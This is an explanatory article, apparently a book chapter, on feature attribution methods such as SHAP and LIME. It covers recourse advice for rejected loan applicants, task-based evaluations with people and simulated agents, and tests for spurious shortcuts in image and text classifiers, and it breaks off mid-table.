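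That defence leaves out probabilities. Suppose that, according to an anchor, the lender rejects 95% of people with savings below 20 and debt above 35. For any sample of 100 such people, some deep tree is consistent with the anchor and approves all of them, because the 5% of exceptions could include them. The anchor is therefore uninformative under the definition. But the lender chose its model before anyone drew the sample, so on average it will reject 95 of the 100, and a user who predicts rejection each time will usually be right. The definition doesn't account for this because it lets us choose the alternative model after seeing the sample.

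An explanation can also be useful without being informative. For example, a weak counterfactual might tell a loan applicant that the lender would approve her if she had savings of $25,000 and nothing else changed. She then knows the decision at a single point. A random sample of continuous data will never include that point, so the explanation does not count as informative under the definition, but it may be the only point she cares about.

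## Telling a rejected loan applicant what to change

Lenders often have to tell rejected applicants the reasons for the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) says that companies typically compute SHAP or LIME scores and send the applicant a list of the highest-scoring features. The list can accurately explain how the model scored her without giving her a way to get the loan.

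### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for its decision. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The CFPB cut back other parts of the regulation in 2026, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that the duty to give reasons remains.

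The CFPB accepts various ways of selecting the reasons. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark. On a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are exactly the scores that completeness and linearity require, with that group as the baseline. The axioms therefore fit this legal duty quite well. But the notices have other purposes, including deterring discrimination and helping applicants correct errors or qualify next time.

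In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. It said it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which a list of feature contributions doesn't show.

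### A correct list that doesn't help

Suppose the lender adds the length of an applicant's credit history to its linear formula, so that

$$f(x) = 4 \cdot \text{savings} - \text{debt} + 2 \cdot \text{years of history},$$

with money in thousands of dollars. It approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant scores 52. The lender compares her with the average person who barely passes, who scores 60.

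| Feature | Applicant | Average person who barely passes | Contribution | Largest change she can make | Score after that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 18 | 15 | +12 | Save 10 more | 92 |
| Debt | 24 | 20 | −4 | Repay 5 | 57 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 10 years | −16 | None | 52 |

Her notice would list credit history and debt. She can't lengthen her history, and if she repaid as much debt as her loan terms allow, she would still be 3 points short. Saving another $2,000 would get her approved, but the notice would omit savings because her balance already counts in her favour.

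Some applicants cannot change their result. In an example from Cheon and colleagues with two yes-or-no features, the most accurate model approves people under 60 with savings of at least $60,000 and rejects everyone else. A 65-year-old with low savings will be rejected however much he saves. With their dataset as the baseline, the average output is 0.25, and knowing either his age or his savings lowers it to zero. SHAP therefore gives each feature a score of $-0.125$, attributing half of the drop to his low savings.

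Interactions between features can also cause a notice to list the wrong ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. The procedure computes Shapley values with an approved applicant as the baseline and reports the factors with the largest values. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to a measure of default risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The two interacting factors each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, even though fixing either interacting factor would remove the whole 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

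### Scoring features by whether changing them works

Cheon and colleagues start from the question of whether an applicant can get approved by changing one feature. Their responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to a feature that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \mid a \in A_j(x)\bigr).$$

The set $A_j(x)$ contains every permitted change to feature $j$, together with its side effects on other features. For example, someone who adds three years to her credit history also gets three years older. If the applicant above can increase her savings by 1, 2, ..., or 10 thousand dollars, nine of the ten changes succeed, so savings gets a score of 0.9. Debt and credit history get zero.

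Computing the score requires only a description of the permitted changes and the ability to query the model. When the features are discrete, an optimisation program lists every point the applicant can reach. When they are continuous, the method draws random changes and discards those that break a rule. Cheon and colleagues used 500 draws per feature. If 1% of changes worked, 500 draws would miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

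The idea was tested on three public credit datasets: a version of the HELOC data with 5,842 people, a German dataset with 1,000, and Give Me Some Credit with 120,268. Several models were trained on each, and the four highest-scoring features were listed for every rejected person. With logistic regression on the HELOC data, 77.3% of SHAP lists and 92.7% of LIME lists contained no feature that could lead to approval if changed alone.

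These figures make the two methods look somewhat worse than they are. In that test, 22.2% of rejected people could not get approved by any permitted change, and another 36.8% had to change at least two features together, so no list of separate features could have helped either group. A fairer measure, which we can calculate from the published figures, is how often a list included a useful feature when there was one. The last column shows the results when the top four features are chosen after excluding those that nobody can change.

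| Dataset (logistic regression) | Rejected people whom one change could help | Helped by LIME's list | Helped by SHAP's list | Helped by SHAP's list of changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 18% | 55% | 72% |
| German | 74.2% | 11% | 0% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 48% | 73% | 92% |

The last three columns show percentages of the people whom one change could help. SHAP did reasonably well on the largest dataset and failed completely on the German one. People in the German dataset had an average of 1.8 useful features out of 36, so four features chosen at random would have included a useful one for about a fifth of them. Removing the features that applicants cannot change raised SHAP's success to 47%, so it probably did worse than chance because those features were the most influential. Lists of changeable features still included nothing useful for many people,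 so it is also necessary to check whether a change would work.

Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only useful features in every test, but this follows from how the scores are defined, so it isn't evidence that the lists help people. Testing whether they do would require an experiment in which applicants receive different lists and later reapply.

### What responsiveness scores give up

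Responsiveness scores don't add up to the applicant's score and don't explain how the lender arrived at it. A feature that nobody can change always scores zero. If a lender rejected people because of their age, age would never appear on the list, which would defeat the purpose of deterring discrimination. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whom no change could help and alerting developers or regulators instead. This seems hard to reconcile with the American rule that lenders must disclose every principal reason. A lender could avoid the problem by sending two lists, one with the reasons for the decision and one with the changes that would reverse it.

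The score also depends heavily on which changes the lender counts as permitted. Cheon and colleagues mention a billion dollars as a possible upper limit on income. With that limit, income would score about 0.999 for someone who needed to earn a million dollars, because nearly all the permitted incomes are higher. They propose weighting changes by difficulty, but someone then has to measure the difficulty for each applicant. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) notes that rules which apply to everyone don't guarantee that advice is feasible for a particular person.

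Scores of zero are the most reliable, because if no permitted change to a feature works, none will work after the applicant's circumstances rule some of them out. A positive score can rise when a new restriction removes changes that fail, so it is not always the upper bound on true responsiveness that Cheon and colleagues call it. For example, if our applicant could deposit money only in blocks of 2 thousand dollars, the score for savings would rise from 0.9 to 1.

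A rejected applicant needs to know the direction and size of the change as well as which feature to change. In a test with continuous features, one person was using 99% of his available credit. The model would approve him if he reduced this to 66%, but not if he reduced it to 55%. Another person earned $4,100 a month, and changing this income would lead to approval only if it fell by at least $581. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME lists included any feature that could lead to approval by itself, would still do so for any change beyond some threshold, and had to move in the direction people would expect.

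### Advice for people between two boundaries

Telling an applicant which direction to change a feature can conflict with robustness, another property researchers often want. An attribution method is robust in this sense if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the input never makes the scores jump. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can both be continuous and always provide recourse.

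They ask very little of a method. Suppose the applicant can move her input by at most a distance $\delta$, and let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs within her reach that would satisfy her. If $T(x)$ is not empty, the attribution must point towards some member of it:

$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and } y \in T(x).$$

The length of the attribution doesn't matter, and any direction that works will do.

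A lender might approve loans of up to 10 thousand dollars because they are small, and loans of 20 thousand or more because it requires collateral for them, but reject everything in between. Suppose applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to 8 thousand dollars. Someone who asked for 11 thousand can succeed only by asking for less, so the attribution score for her loan amount must be negative. Someone who asked for 19 thousand can succeed only by asking for more, so his score must be positive. If the score varies continuously between them, it must be zero for some amount between 12 and 18 thousand. An applicant who asked for that amount could succeed by asking for either more or less, but a score of zero doesn't indicate either change.

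The conflict depends on how much applicants can change the amount they request. If they could change it by only 4 thousand dollars, nobody who asked for about 15 thousand could reach either boundary, and the score could safely pass through zero there. If they could change it by 10 thousand or more, the lender could tell everyone to ask for less. For changes to a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues characterise exactly which models cause the conflict. The full theorem covers counterfactual explanations and any attribution method, whereas the earlier impossibility result covers only complete and linear methods.

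Van Erven's failed attempts to submit a photograph for a Dutch railway card inspired another example. A program accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When they are equally bright, darkening either one enough would get the picture accepted, but SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients give every pixel a score of zero. The tested versions of SHAP and LIME also produced flat maps that don't show what to change.

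Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse should take priority over robustness, which seems right. If the lender tells everyone who requested less than 15 thousand dollars to ask for less and everyone else to ask for more, two nearly identical applicants get opposite advice, but both can follow it and get a loan. The lender could also give each applicant all the directions that work. Responsiveness scores avoid the conflict because they don't include a direction. Everyone who requested between 12 and 18 thousand gets a score of 0.375, because the amounts that lead to approval make up 6 thousand dollars of the 16 thousand dollar permitted range.

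### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the lender, which we have so far assumed wants to help, often has an incentive not to, because the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision. A lender facing a complaint can choose from many explanations and would prefer one that nobody can contest, whereas a developer debugging a model wants the most informative one available.

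The lender can choose the attribution method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could be quite different even when their predictions agreed. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

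The axioms do little to limit this freedom. In the credit history example, suppose the lender compares the applicant only with people who barely passed despite having 2 years of history. If their average savings are 20 thousand dollars and their average debt is 22 thousand, they score 62. Her contributions become $-8$ for savings, $-2$ for debt and zero for credit history. Savings have replaced credit history as the main reason for her rejection, and credit history no longer counts against her. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness and linearity, and both compare her with people near the pass mark. This comparison happens to give her better advice, but a lender could use the same freedom to hide a factor it did not want to defend. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the comparison group.

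Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner who can query the model should test its decisions directly and ignore the lender's explanations. This is convincing for questions like whether the lender treats two groups differently. Recourse advice is a partial exception because applicants can test it themselves. If the lender tells someone that $2,000 more in savings will be enough and then rejects her again, she knows the advice was wrong or the lender has changed its model.

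### Contesting the decision

An applicant who believes the lender made a mistake needs something other than advice on what to change. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which takes the decision as correct, from contestation, which seeks evidence that it was wrong. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise her chance of approval. She may reasonably find this absurd. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is correct and LIME fits the model well, the conflict shows only that the model's estimates are wrong for some inputs close to hers, and the decision about her could still be right.

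They identify three kinds of evidence that should carry more weight with the lender. One is an error in her data, if correcting it would reverse the decision. To find such errors, she needs to see her record and try other values in the model. Another is information that the model doesn't use but that shows she will repay. The third is disagreement among equally good models. If 40% of the models that the lender's training procedure produces would approve her and 60% would reject her, a model drawn from that procedure has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. This bound applies to the procedure and doesn't show how likely her particular rejection is to be wrong.

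SHAP and LIME provide none of this evidence, although a list of factors may suggest which entries in her record to check first. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly argues that a successful challenge needs compelling evidence, and that errors sometimes originate outside the model's internal logic. In the cases that *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined, only 1 of 11 people or groups without access to evidence got a favourable outcome. The sample is small, and the paper does not claim that the others would have succeeded with access.

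## The same explanations compared on three tasks

A list of contributions suits a lender who has to itemise a score, while slopes suit an applicant who is deciding what to change. If that is right, the ranking of attribution methods should change with the task. The most direct test of this is *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), which compared LIME, SHAP and other explanations on three tasks, using both human participants and a machine learning model that stood in for them.

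### Training a model to do the participant's job

The procedure, called SimEvals (short for simulated evaluations), is meant to help researchers choose which explanations to test in expensive experiments with people. The researcher first decides exactly what a participant would see, such as a person's record and its SHAP scores. She labels each case with the correct answer to the question participants would face. She then trains a separate model, called the agent, to predict the answer from that information, and measures its accuracy on new cases. She repeats this for each type of explanation and once with no explanation. If the agent is much more accurate with one explanation than with the others, that explanation contains more information about the answer.

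The agent can learn how to read the scores during training, without being told, for example, that the answer depends on the sign of one score or the sum of all of them. This makes the test lenient on attribution methods, because a method does badly only if the agent finds no way to use its scores.

For the first task, Chen and colleagues compared the agent's results with those from an earlier experiment. For the other two, they recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each type of explanation. Each worker practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

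| Task | Who answered | LIME | SHAP | Additive model | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | People | 81.9% | not tested | not tested | 70.7% |
| | Agent | 94.2% | 94.5% | 89.5% | 82.3% |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | People | 69.4% | 41.4% | 45.7% | 48.6% |
| | Agent | 99.7% | 64.9% | 63.5% | 60.3% |
| Detect an error in the training data | People | 48.0% | 67.4% | 64.4% | 40.7% |
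| | Agent | 75.9% | 100% | 100% | 67.3% |

The additive model is a sum of one-feature functions, and its explanations are the values of those functions. The agent had 16 training examples in the first task and 1,000 in the second. In the third task, each example included explanations for 1,000 people. The group without an explanation in that task saw the model's predictions.

LIME was the best method for the second task and SHAP for the third. In each case, people who had the other method did no better than guessing.

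### Predicting the model's output

The human results for the first task come from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested 32 students. One of the models in the study was a neural network that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, the students studied 16 cases with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new people. They studied the same 16 cases again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In another test, they saw a case with the network's prediction and then predicted its output after a random change to the record, first without an explanation and then with one. The network was wrong on half of the cases, so knowing who really earned more did not help the students predict its output.

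On the census data, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points. Anchors raised it by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues present these figures as results for predicting the output of new cases, but they combine both tests. LIME's gain in that test alone was 5.7 points across the census data and film reviews (95% confidence interval about −3 to 15). On film reviews alone, LIME's gain across both tests was only 1 point.

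The evidence for LIME is weaker than it looks in the table, because Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data. If no method had any effect and the ten comparisons were independent, there would be a 13% chance of at least one p-value as low as LIME's 0.014.

Their results also hint that the best method depends on the task. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted the effect of a change, but not when they predicted new cases. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would answer correctly, so the ratings would not have shown which method worked best.

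The agent had an easier task than the students. Hase and Bansal kept the explained cases separate from those the students had to predict, because an explanation can reveal the answer. Their LIME display included LIME's own estimate of the output. The agent received the explanation for the case it had to predict, including LIME's estimate. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent only LIME's weights, its accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%.

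SHAP scores also reveal the model's prediction, because completeness means that anyone who knows the average output can add the scores to it and get the prediction. After 1,000 examples, the agent was right 99.3% of the time. Here an axiom does predict success at a task. But computing SHAP scores requires running the model, so whoever provides them could provide the output instead.

### Judging whether raising a feature raises the output

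The second task was based on *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), which argues that a positive SHAP score doesn't show which way to move a feature. In its example, the model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, and $x$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, which is the maximum, so any change to $x$ would lower it. The average output is 0, so her SHAP score is 2. Since her value is above average and its score is positive, she might wrongly conclude that raising $x$ would help.

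They also object to Shapley's linearity axiom, which they call additivity. The axiom leads to sensible scores for a linear model, but they see little reason to expect sensible scores when a model's features interact. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, SHAP gives every feature the same score, even when one feature's value is far larger than the others.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out any guarantee that SHAP will answer such questions, but people might still manage with the scores they get. Chen and colleagues tested this with invented furniture prices. Workers saw an item's height, length and price, with an importance score for each measurement, and had to say whether a longer item would cost more. Each item had its own model, trained on data from a function of the form

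$$y = 30 \pm \bigl[(x_1 - a)^2 - (x_2 - b)^2\bigr],$$

where $x_1$ is the height, $x_2$ is the length, and $a$ and $b$ are random numbers between 10 and 15. Depending on the sign, the price is either highest or lowest at length $b$.

This function is a sum of one-feature functions, so we can work out SHAP's scores. The training data cover lengths up to 5 units on either side of $b$, over which the squared distance averages 25/3. If the price peaks at $b$, the score for length is

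$$\phi_2 = \frac{25}{3} - (x_2 - b)^2.$$

Suppose an item has length 12. Its score is about 4.3 whether the peak is at 14 or at 10, but a longer item would cost more in the first case and less in the second. The score shows how far the item is from the peak but not which side it is on.

A reader could sometimes work out the side, because the peak can't be below 10 or above 15. The test items had lengths between 11.25 and 13.75, which left both sides possible three quarters of the time. With exact SHAP scores, even someone who knew how the researchers had made the data could therefore be right at most 62.5% of the time. The agent's 64.9%, with a standard error of 3.1 points, is consistent with this limit. The additive model's components have the same values as SHAP scores, so they were just as unhelpful.

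The scores are still correct as contributions. In an example from the workers' instructions, height has a score of −8.3 and length a score of 6.3. They sum to −2, and the item costs $28, $2 less than the average of $30.

### Which version of LIME?

LIME's success on furniture depends on its settings. When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, LIME with the default four bins scores a feature by taking its function's average in the item's bin and subtracting its average in the other bins. The bins just below and just above the peak have the same average, so the feature gets the same score in either. This version shares SHAP's weakness, and the agent could not have been right 99.7% of the time with it.

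Chen and colleagues therefore almost certainly turned off the bins. According to its documentation, LIME perturbs numerical features with Gaussian noise, and without bins it fits a line to the noisy values, as C-LIME does. The score is then a slope, which is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other, so its sign gives the answer.

The students in Hase and Bansal's study saw the other version. Their display added LIME's weights to a constant to get the estimated output, which makes sense only if LIME switches features on and off. The first two tasks therefore probably used different kinds of LIME score, although LIME did best in both among the methods tested on people.

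Workers needed to look only at the sign of LIME's score for length, yet their accuracy averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 28 points between workers. Chen and colleagues believe that many workers learned how to use the scores and others did not. In a pilot, the instructions said that a positive score means a measurement contributes to a high price, and many participants took this to mean that increasing the measurement would raise the price. That rule works for slopes, but it is right only about half the time for SHAP, even though the instructions described SHAP correctly. Chen and colleagues removed this explanation from the final study.

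The SHAP group's 41.4% is below chance, but the scores probably didn't actively mislead workers. The scores are the same on both sides of the peak, and the group's result did not differ significantly from that of workers without an explanation.

### Detecting an error in the training data

In the third task, workers had to say whether the data used to train an income model contained an error. The error was that some high earners' missing ages were replaced with the average age, 38, so the model treated being exactly 38 as a sign of a high income. Kaur and others had earlier planted the same error in a study of 11 data scientists, and 4 of them noticed it. Chen and colleagues showed workers plots of 1,000 people's scores against their ages and other features.

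SHAP reveals this error for the same reason it fails on furniture prices. Its score depends on the height of the curve at a person's own value, so a jump at 38 produces a spike in the plot. Suppose being 38 adds 2 to the model's output, age otherwise has no effect, and 5% of people are 38. SHAP then gives age a score of 1.9 for everyone who is 38 and −0.1 for everyone else.

LIME smooths the spike away. If it puts ages 38 to 47 in one bin and draws each age equally often, it spreads the jump over ten ages and gives them all a score of 0.2. Turning the bins off doesn't help, because a rise and fall in the output within a couple of years has little effect on the slope of a line fitted to a wider range of ages.

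The ranking reverses because the tasks need different information. To predict the effect of a longer table, a worker needs the slope of price against length at the table's current length. To notice a suspicious age, she has to compare the curve's height at that age with its height at nearby ages. She also needs many explanations, because the error affects the whole model. With SHAP, the agent's accuracy was 63% when it had the explanation for one person, 84% with ten and 99.8% with a hundred.

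Duplicate columns are another common error, and the agent detected them much better with SHAP than with LIME. Kumar and colleagues show how duplicates can affect Shapley values computed from conditional expectations. Suppose learning the value of either of two features raises the expected output by 6, and then learning the other adds nothing. Each feature gets a score of 3. If the data include an exact copy of the second feature, all three get 2, so the first feature loses a third of its score even though the predictions haven't changed. This would be a nuisance for an auditor comparing the importance of two features.

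The best method can also depend on the data. In *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Plumb and colleagues randomly flipped 1% of the labels in four datasets and trained agents to detect the change. The agent did slightly better with the additive model's scores than with SHAP on census data (86% against 81%), but much better with SHAP on data about online shoppers (93% against 68%).

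### How much the comparison shows

The experiments with people had only 20 workers per group, so the 95% confidence intervals extend 5 to 12 points on either side of the averages. LIME's advantage on furniture prices is fairly secure, with p-values below 0.01 against every alternative. SHAP's advantage over LIME on the data error is less secure, with a p-value of 0.041. However, the agent showed both differences too, and both follow from what the methods compute.

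The furniture task was also unusually unfavorable to SHAP. Every price curve had a peak or a trough near the item, and the items were equally likely to be on either side of it. Chen and colleagues used only two features because workers in the pilots struggled with three or more. The result proves that the ranking can reverse, but we can't infer from it how often SHAP would mislead people about a typical lending model, where more savings may nearly always help the applicant.

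The agent's failures predict how people will perform more reliably than its successes do. People can't use information that the scores don't contain, but they often miss information that is there, as the gap between 99.7% and 69.4% shows. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, gives such agents' lack of cognitive biases as a reason not to replace human participants with them yet.

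Even an agent's failure needs checking, because the agent may be the wrong kind of model. When Chen and colleagues replaced their neural network with an ensemble of decision trees, the ensemble scored 48% on furniture with LIME after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on fraud detection, found that SimEvals generally agreed with an earlier study with people.

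### Language models as participants

Language models can also stand in for people, following the same written instructions without special training. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven models to repeat a study of counterfactual and causal explanations and reproduced most of its conclusions. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried 14 models on adaptations of five published studies. They found an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones.

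This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and a random ordering of three items has a 50% chance of a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one. In one of these studies, which did involve SHAP, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by editing its training data. They did best with a dashboard that combined information about the data with SHAP scores and decision rules, and worst with the scores and rules alone. The rankings from Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, two of the newest models tested, each had a correlation of −0.5 with this order.

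Kenny and colleagues point out that a language model can misjudge how much two explanations help people and still rank them correctly. The ranking is certain to be correct if the model's two errors differ by less than the true difference in how much the explanations help. The researchers therefore expect rankings to be most reliable when the explanations are very different in kind. LIME and SHAP both produce a list of numbers, so a language model may have trouble telling which would help people more.

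Prior knowledge causes a further problem when the task is to predict a classifier's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models examples of a text classifier's predictions, with explanations that included LIME scores. Half of the classifier's predictions in the test were wrong, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%. But on several datasets, the main language model tested scored above 70% with only a task description and the class names. To do this, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little for three of the four language models, and the fourth did worse with them.

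*ConSim* (2025), which introduced the procedure that Poché and colleagues tested, tried to prevent such shortcuts by replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1". Poché and colleagues found that the best explanation was then one that only named the predicted class. This revealed what each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this explanation in every such test so that researchers can check whether a method succeeds in the same way. The SimEvals agent is less exposed to the problem because it starts with no knowledge of furniture or incomes. On furniture prices, it also could not learn one price curve for all items, because each item had its own.

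## Finding features a model should not be using

A model can learn a shortcut that works in its training data and fails elsewhere, like the income model that treated being exactly 38 as a sign of high earnings. Image classifiers are prone to this. If one hospital puts a tag on its X-rays and treats more young children than other hospitals, a model that estimates bone age can learn to use the tag instead of the bones. Developers use attributions to catch such spurious features before release, but a method that satisfies completeness and linearity may still fail to reveal them.

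A developer may already suspect that the model uses the tag and want to confirm it, or may suspect nothing and need to discover it. These two tasks are easy to confuse because a heat map with a bright spot over the tag looks like a discovery to anyone who already knows about it.

### Planting a feature and checking that the model uses it

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a real model uses, so researchers train a model to use a known shortcut and check whether it shows up in the attributions. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network classified backgrounds with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds. The researchers reasoned that an ideal attribution would give the whole score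 to the background.

A method that gave part of the score to the bird might still be right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it did well on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone.

They make everything except the planted feature useless for predicting the label. They start with photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability $r$, and flip it otherwise. A classifier that sees only the original photographs has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. They then alter the photographs that now have one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. If $r$ is 0.5, the birds don't help predict the labels, so any model that does well must be using the watermark. With 200 test photographs, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is about $10^{-44}$.

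A model can also learn from a missing watermark. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the model may recognise the second class by its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution scores in either place as correct.

Other researchers test the trained model for the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how many it now assigned to the class trained with the signal. They treated a model as reliant on the signal if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal.

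In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) enlarged their text datasets by 20%. They inserted invented words into the added passages and made the labels depend only on those words. On new passages of this kind, models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. The accurate models must therefore have used the invented words.

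### How much of the score lands on the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 bird classifiers with $r = 0.5$ and five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blur, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. For the 70% of models that were more than 95% accurate, they measured the share of the total attribution inside the altered region $R$:

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in R} |\phi_j|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}.$$

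The share of a method's score that falls in the altered region should be close to 100%, but no method achieved that consistently. SHAP did best, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and GradCAM (which uses activity inside the network). When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put an average of 69% of its score there, compared with 40% for a random map.

The method that satisfies the most axioms won this test, but the axioms helped less than one might have expected. If a model used only the watermark, the dummy axiom would require every other pixel to score zero, but a trained network's output depends at least slightly on nearly every pixel, so the axiom rarely applies. Completeness doesn't help either, because it constrains only the signed sum of the scores. Suppose the scores on a watermark are all positive and add up to 1, while 5,000 other pixels score 0.0001 each and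 another 5,000 score −0.0001 each. The scores outside the watermark cancel, so the total is still 1, but they make up half of the attribution in absolute value.

Watermarks were easier to find when present than when absent, so a heat map could mislead a developer about why the model gave a negative answer. Unfortunately, SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, which developers can find without help.

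In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the birds also carried some information. If $r$ is 0.6, the original photograph allows at most 60% accuracy. We can treat the watermark and the rest of the photograph as two players sharing the 50-point gain from guessing to perfect accuracy. The watermark adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is at least 45 of the 50 points, or 90%. SHAP followed the predicted pattern for watermarks but not for other alterations. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning because people generally accept Shapley's axioms. However, SHAP divides up the output for one image, while their calculation divides up accuracy over many images, so SHAP can satisfy the axioms in its own game and still give a different answer from theirs.

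They recommend testing any attribution method before using it on a real model. The developer trains a model that must use a known feature and checks that the method highlights it. This seems worth doing, especially if the planted feature resembles the kind of shortcut the developer is worried about.

### Bugs that leave no trace in a heat map

Adebayo and colleagues (2020) compared about 15 methods on four kinds of bug. For the sky and bamboo backgrounds, they measured how visually similar each heat map was to an ideal one that marks only the background, with 1 meaning identical. Integrated Gradients had the highest score, 0.70. KernelSHAP, which approximates values that satisfy the same axioms, scored 0.58, slightly below the plain gradient's 0.62. They also reported similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 with a second target, but they built that target partly from each method's own attribution for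 an empty background, so high scores there mean less.

Mislabelled training data were much harder to detect. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared the heat maps for mislabelled images with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. This failure isn't surprising, because a model can use the same part of an image to predict a different label.

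For the third bug, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer. Several methods that change how gradients pass back through the network, including guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same picture. The completeness axiom doesn't rule this out. It requires the sum of the scores to change whenever the output does, but a method could satisfy it by multiplying one fixed picture by a different number each time, and the heat maps would look identical.

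The fourth bug was giving a network images of a kind it had not been trained on. For pictures of clothing, the Integrated Gradients maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits had uncorrelated pixel rankings but a visual similarity of 0.69, so a developer who only looked at the maps would miss the difference.

The study also showed 54 people predictions and attributions from various dog-breed classifiers and asked whether they would recommend the classifiers for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With the gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the classifier that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal one. With Integrated Gradients, both got 3. Most participants noticed that the highlighted area was not what they expected for the classifier that relied on backgrounds, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the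 models with other bugs more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

The most informative results from the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues concern the hospital tag. They made heat maps of tagged images for models that relied on the tag and models that didn't, then measured how similar each map was to an ideal one that marks only the tag. Each cell gives the similarity first for a model that relied on the tag, then for one that didn't.

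| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
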